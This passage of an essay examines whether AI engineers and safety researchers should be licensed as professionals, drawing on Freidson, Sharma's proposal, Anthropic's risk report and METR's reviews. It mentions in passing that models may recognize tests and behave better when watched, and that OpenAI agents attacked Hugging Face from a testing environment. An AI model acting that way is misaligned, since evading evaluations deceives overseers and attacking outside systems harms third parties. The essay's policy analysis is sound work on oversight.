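A license would still make researchers more willing to object. In the earlier model, an AI researcher who stood to lose $500,000 and valued a clear conscience at $20,000 objected only if the chance of punishment was below 4%. If the researcher also had a license worth $2 million and a 5% chance of losing it for a wrong approval, the threshold would rise to 24%. These numbers are invented, and Sharma's exemption for research would weaken the effect. If someone who lost the license could move to a research lab, the license might be worth only $500,000, and the threshold would fall to 9%.

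The British Computer Society (BCS), Britain's chartered institute for IT, also wants AI to professionalize. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech that the BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, gave in Edinburgh in September 2026. Logan called AI assurance, the work of checking whether an AI system is safe and does what its supplier claims, an "emerging profession". She therefore has in mind an occupation of people who check AI systems, while Sharma would license the people who build them. The BCS leads a group that is helping the British government lay the foundations for the AI assurance profession.

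In a survey, four out of five BCS members said they wanted recognized ethical training or certification. The members range from students to senior executives across the tech industry, so the result is weak evidence about staff at the leading AI companies. It is also easier to want a certificate than to accept a body that can revoke it. Logan set a harder test when she said that professionalism includes moments when "you're required to challenge something, even if doing so is awkward".

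The idea has reached Congress, where a policy adviser mentioned Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham. Congress may not act on it soon. *Licensing AI Engineers*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, points out that people have debated for decades whether to license software engineers.

### How much of the model exists already?

AI safety work meets some of the conditions Freidson thought professional control depended on, but not the ones that usually require help from the state.

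| Part of Freidson's model | AI safety work in 2026 | Under Sharma's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion and formal knowledge | Much discretion, little settled theory | Detailed standards, still unwritten |
| Exclusive jurisdiction | None | Only licensed engineers build commercial AI |
| Labor-market shelter | Scarce skills but no required credential | A federal license |
| Control of training | Shared by universities and employers | Compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics |
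| Ideology | A strong sense of duty, but disagreement about what it requires | A code that puts the public first |

Scarcity gives good safety researchers bargaining power. They can ask for a larger budget as a condition of staying, or leave for a competitor and tell reporters why. But nothing reserves safety work for them, so a company can assign a risk assessment to a product engineer instead. They also hold this power only as individuals, and only if the company badly wants to keep them. Freidson's kind of shelter would protect even an average researcher in a crowded field, who may well be the one running an important test.

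Only a few companies train the most capable models. These employers resemble the powerful clients of Chicago's corporate lawyers. AI researchers are arguably in a weaker position than those lawyers were, because they lose access to a company's unreleased models and internal records when they leave, whereas a lawyer who loses a client can still read the law. A license would reserve the work for researchers, but the companies would still own the models.

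This also limits the occupation's control of training. A professor can teach statistics and the published methods, but an unreleased model is available only at the company that built it. People therefore probably learn much of the job from the employer whose judgment they should be able to resist.

Ideology looks like the strongest part, since more than a thousand employees signed the July letter asking for slower development. But people who share a sense of public duty can disagree about what it requires. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. An engineer who believes this might approve a model of doubtful safety in good conscience, because falling behind would seem more dangerous. Sharma acknowledges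 that many developers already think they are benefiting humanity. An oath to put society first wouldn't change their minds, because they could swear it sincerely.

### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that ethical principles would do less for AI than they had for medicine. He reasoned that AI developers had no common aims and no duty to put the people affected by their work first. They also lacked a history of settled professional practice, proven ways to turn principles into decisions, and strong legal or professional accountability.

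Practice has changed the most. Companies now publish long arguments about specific dangers, where many once published lists of values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (AI models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, which they couldn't do with a promise to be fair and transparent.

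Accountability has also grown, but it falls on companies. California can penalize a developer that ignores its own safety framework, while no researcher anywhere can lose the right to assess AI models for doing it badly. Mittelstadt's point about common aims seems to have held up well, since people disagree about whether a company serves the public by slowing down or by staying ahead.

### Can peers tell good judgment from bad?

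The legal scholar Bryan Choi has explored treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he doubts that this would suit AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalize, since having to write standards would force the field to mature. Doctors don't always know why the drugs they prescribe work, yet medicine is a profession. Even a young field can write rough standards that ban the worst practices, such as using weather data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz.

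That is a good answer for the Covid tools, which reviewers said had basic errors. It is less convincing for frontier safety staff, who have to judge whether a model might act dangerously against its developers' wishes.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

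Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that its models have "stronger covert capabilities" than it believes, and that they recognize tests more often than it believes. An engineer testing a gas valve doesn't have to worry about the valve recognizing the test and behaving better because of it.

Specialists can disagree even when they see much of the same evidence. On a different danger, AI that automates AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The models scored so high on Anthropic's best tests in this area that the tests were no longer of much use.

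A licensing board would have trouble punishing anyone for reaching the wrong conclusion in a dispute like this, but it could still judge the reasoning. METR (2026) did so in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The October reviewers also judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it, much as a medical tribunal can fault a careless operation that the patient survived. Peers can evidently recognize a weak argument about AI risk, but they haven't yet agreed on what would make one sufficient, and a signature is supposed to certify that the argument is sufficient.

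The customary care standard makes this gap more dangerous. It protects an engineer who holds a minority view, as long as the view has responsible support, which is sensible while a field is still experimenting. But a company could then choose its approver from the most optimistic school of thought, and the board could do nothing about it. Customs can also drift, as they did with the space shuttle's O-rings. If every company released models after tests that a dangerous model could pass, that would count as customary care.

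### Incumbents, delays and foreign rivals

Sharma acknowledges that professions have often used licensing to keep competitors out. She also worries that a profession may lower its standards or fail to enforce them, and quotes a description of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Her remedies are to fund the board properly, open its proceedings, give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, and appoint equal numbers of practicing AI engineers and non-practitioners. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that exposed state licensing boards to antitrust claims, though the board she proposes is federal.

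Because so many outsiders judge AI safety work, its practitioners would have a weaker form of professional control. That may be an advantage, given Freidson's early criticism of medicine.

Sharma argues that licensing individuals is better for small firms than licensing companies or models, because engineers can leave a big employer and show investors their credentials. This is plausible for the license itself, but the plan also requires insurance, record-keeping and courses. These would be a minor expense for a company with thousands of engineers and a serious one for a startup with five, so the plan could still favor the companies it is meant to restrain.

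The exemption for research would prevent some of the delay that critics fear, but it has become much harder to defend since 2025. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, before OpenAI had sold them to any customer. Anthropic argues in its report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. A board that followed Sharma's exemption closely might require a license to sell a tool for sorting résumés, but not to run a thousand unreleased agents in a laboratory. Sharma told Gosier that she had not expected rogue AI to become a problem so soon.

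Foreign competition is a problem for almost any national rule. In the same interview, Sharma said the United States was unlikely to slow down unless its rivals agreed to do so too, because comparably powerful models were coming out of China. An American license wouldn't bind the engineers who build those models. Congress could require a licensed engineer to approve every model sold in the United States, including foreign ones, just as imported heaters have to meet local rules. But that would do little about models that anyone can download from abroad. Licensing would still have some value, because a careless laboratory in California can cause a disaster whatever happens in China, and the United States doesn't need a treaty to try to prevent that.

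### When AI agents do the research

Companies increasingly use AI to build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's own agents speed up its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI says humans are still central. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei's reply treated this as ordinary business.

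OpenAI's results suggest that machines may take over checking before building, rather than leaving the checking to people. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Anthropic's report even includes a review by its model Claude of the company's assessment of the risks Claude poses.

A profession can survive a shift from doing work to supervising it. Doctors direct nurses and technicians, and a civil engineer can put a seal on drawings that somebody else made. But a supervisor has to understand the work well enough to know when to reject it. Junior researchers presumably learn a lot from tasks that take an afternoon, and agents are taking over those tasks. In twenty years the people with the authority to reject an agent's work may never have done that work.

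Automation would also weaken researchers' bargaining power. In the model, the researcher with $2 million in shares could recover three-quarters of the loss at a competitor. If competitors were hiring few people and the researcher could recover only a quarter, refusing would put $1.5 million at risk, and the threshold for objecting would fall from 24% to 8%, even with a license. A reserved decision would become more useful, because a company that could replace every researcher with agents would still need one human signature.

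### Narrower options

Legislators could license only the people who sign release decisions. Any person or AI agent could then build and test a model, and examiners could focus on perhaps a few dozen approvers without having to define AI engineering. The rule would also have to cover large-scale use inside a company, because the danger now lies there. Anthropic already conducts a review before internal deployment, so it could easily add the signature to that review.

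A few dozen approvers wouldn't be a profession in Freidson's sense. They could hardly run their own schools, and they would know each other too well to discipline each other impartially. Each would also depend on colleagues' test results. The company could look for the approver most willing to sign, which is easier while approvers have no common standard.

A regulator could also appoint company employees to approve models on its behalf, as the FAA does for aircraft at Boeing. The regulator would write the standards, so this could begin before a profession matured, and a government agency would support employees who refused to approve a model. But the FAA could take over issuing certificates from Boeing only because it had its own inspectors to do it. An AI regulator would need specialists too, and would have to hire them from the same small pool as the companies, on government salaries.

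Governments could also rely on outside auditors, who don't need a promotion from the company they examine, but much depends on the terms of the audit. For the October review, METR's researchers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. In the same month, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

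Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public can check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR on much that they can't check. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence.

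*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

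The same ties help to make METR an outside reference group. A safety researcher at Anthropic is more likely to care what METR's staff think of a risk assessment after years of having lunch with them, but those lunches also make it harder for METR's staff to write that the researcher's work was poor. A larger occupation can have strangers audit a member's work while friends serve as the reference group. AI safety has too few specialists to do that easily. METR has nevertheless publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning several times this year, so Gyges is probably too harsh about METR's independence. The essay is right about METR's lack of authority, because none of those criticisms could have stopped a release.
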